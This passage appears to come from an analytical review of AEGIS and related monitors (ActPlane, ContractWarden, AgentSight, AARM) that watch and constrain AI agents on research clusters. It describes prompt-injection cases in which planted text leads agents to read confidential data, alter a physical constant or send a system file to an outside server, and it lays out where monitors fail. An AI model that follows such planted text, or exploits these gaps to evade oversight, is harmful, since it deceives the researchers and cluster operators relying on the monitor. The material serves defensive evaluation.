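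Agents make heavy use of the operations that AEGIS slows most. For each job submitted, agents at Harvard ran 28 times as many commands for viewing and editing files as people did. They also searched through whole directories 6.7 times as often per user. A centre should therefore measure the slowdown on real agent work before relying on the simulated figures.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor that also enforces rules for agents through eBPF. It slowed recorded agent sessions by only 1.9%, because agents spend much of their time waiting for a language model to reply. It slowed compilation of the Linux kernel, which involves constant file access, by 8.4%.

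The central verifier may be a tighter constraint on a large machine. With agents on 5,000 nodes, it would receive 5,000 bundles of evidence every second. The AEGIS team acknowledges that the current verifier is not the final design for systems with thousands of nodes.

To check for false alarms, the team simulated six legitimate workflows with 42 actions in total. The workflows included two agents that were allowed to share files and one that came close to its limit on outgoing data. AEGIS raised no alerts.

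The sample of 42 actions is too small to show that false alarms would be rare. Even if the actions had been a random sample of agents' work, the result would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from zero to about 7%. Agents at Harvard issued a median of 3.5 commands a minute. If each command counts as one action, a 7% rate would mean a false alarm roughly every four minutes at that pace.

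Ordinary research also involves actions that are hard to list in advance. At Harvard, 77% of agent users had an agent fetch something from outside the cluster, most often code or software packages. If the agent in project A found that a missing package had caused the failure and tried to download it, the profile above would treat the download as a violation. Zheng and colleagues describe false alarms that block legitimate science as one of the unsolved problems in controlling agents on these machines.

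### What AEGIS allows before it responds

AEGIS does not prevent the first forbidden action, as the team acknowledges. A hijacked agent that wastes a second of computing time does little harm, but in that second it could instead send out a password or overwrite the only copy of a result.

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks such actions before they take effect. For each file or directory on a list, a language model suggests whether to allow access, deny it, or let the agent read the data but not use the network afterwards. A person confirms every choice before the agent starts, and the kernel then enforces it. The network restriction also applies to other programs that receive the data through a file or another supported channel.

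All 570 runs of ContractWarden's 19 security tests gave the required result. ContractWarden added more overhead than AEGIS did in simulation. Programs that did little except open and read files took 12% to 13% longer on a virtual machine and 36% to 62% longer on a faster physical machine.

The network restriction also stops any agent that uses a company's language model, because the agent can no longer contact its model after reading a restricted file. Simply denying access would work well for the doctoral student's confidential dataset, which the agent never needs. Blocking therefore suits a short list of valuable files, while a monitor like AEGIS can cover activity that nobody wants to forbid outright.

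AEGIS also depends on the kernel, the monitor on each node and the scheduler, and assumes that all three are sound. An attacker with full control of a node could falsify the evidence, and one who controlled the scheduler could prevent the response. Metere tries to reduce this dependence in Enclawed by keeping each node's signing key in a separate hardware device. AEGIS's assumption is reasonable for an agent hijacked by planted text, which starts with only its user's permissions, but it leaves attacks on the cluster itself to other defences.

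### Who writes the profile

If a profile allows too much, AEGIS will not report the extra actions as violations. The AEGIS paper accepts this limitation and recommends that people review inferred profiles where security is especially important. Wide use of AEGIS would probably depend on templates or on profiles written by a language model.

*Attestation is All You Need* reports no test of how often the profiles a model infers omit something the task needs or permit something it does not. The successful attack tests therefore show only how AEGIS performs when it is given suitable rules. In Noyan's tests of permission prediction, even the best classifiers made frequent errors on office tasks, which suggests that supplying suitable rules is a large part of the problem.

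ActPlane's safety test gives some idea of how well inferred rules might work. Zheng and colleagues used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that asked an agent to do something with a harmful side effect, such as exposing passwords. Before each task, a model read only the task description and wrote rules for the kernel to enforce. Without rules, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. The rules stopped 78 of these (74%). They also interrupted 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without them.

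With those rules, the danger was in the request itself, so the model could read about it and forbid it. An AEGIS profile would lack this advantage when planted text hijacks an agent, because the user's request is harmless and doesn't indicate what to forbid.

Models also tend to drop conditions when they turn sentences into rules. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found that 60% of the generated policies that should have depended on ownership lacked the necessary condition, as did 44% of those that should have depended on something's status. A rule about "the assigned nurse", for example, could become one that admits every nurse. Similarly, a request about one failed run in project A could produce a profile that covers the whole project.

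A profile that is too broad is hard to notice in use. Researchers will complain about false alarms if a profile is too narrow, but an overly broad one causes none, so the centre may take the lack of alerts as a sign that all is well. Before using inferred profiles, a centre should therefore test them with actions they ought to forbid.

### Staying within the profile and doing what the user wanted

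*Attestation is All You Need* complains that existing defences check "identity, but not intent", and presents AEGIS as a way to verify that an agent's behaviour still matches its task. What AEGIS verifies is narrower. It checks whether the recorded actions stay within a written profile, which is somebody's approximation of the task. The two can differ in either direction:

| Agent's action | Within the profile? | Did the researcher want it? |
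|---|---|---|
| Read the failed job's log | Yes | Yes |
| Open a confidential file in project B because of planted text | No | No |
| Open project B's settings because the researcher has now asked for a comparison | No | Yes |
| Correct a mistyped file name in run 112's settings | Yes | Yes |
| Change a physical constant in those settings because of planted text | Yes | No |

AEGIS would handle three of these actions correctly. It would wrongly flag the comparison, though the researcher could fix that by issuing a new profile. It would accept the altered constant because the agent is allowed to edit that file. The evidence records which file the agent changed, but not whether the new value is right.

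More detailed profiles would help only up to a point, because many rules concern things that the kernel cannot easily check. Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 rules from the agent instruction files of 64 software projects. ActPlane could enforce about 45% of them by watching programs, files and network connections. Another 38%, such as a rule about physical constants, depended on what was inside a file. The remaining 17% concerned things like reasoning or writing style.

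Another approach, *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), monitors the agent's conversation with its language model as well as its actions. It captures the text of the conversation on the agent's computer, outside the encrypted connection, and matches it with the commands and file operations that follow. A second language model then assesses whether the actions fit the agent's stated goal.

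In one test, an agent that was supposed to build a program found a hidden instruction on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. The second model correctly concluded that sending the file did not fit the goal. Monitoring slowed the agent's work by an average of 2.9%.

This comes closer to checking intent than AEGIS does, but the only security evidence is one case study, which did not measure false alarms. Like other model judges, the second model might follow the planted text. Researchers might object to a centre recording their agents' conversations, which can contain unpublished ideas.

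Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, argues that kernel monitoring alone cannot determine whether an action fits the user's intent. An AARM system also uses the original request and the agent's earlier actions. Like Faramesh, it can hold an action instead of deciding itself whether to allow or refuse it. AARM does this when the context is insufficient or contradictory.

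In project A, a system of this kind could hold any change to a physical constant until the researcher confirmed it. Someone would first have to specify which settings are physical constants, and the researcher would have to know the correct value.
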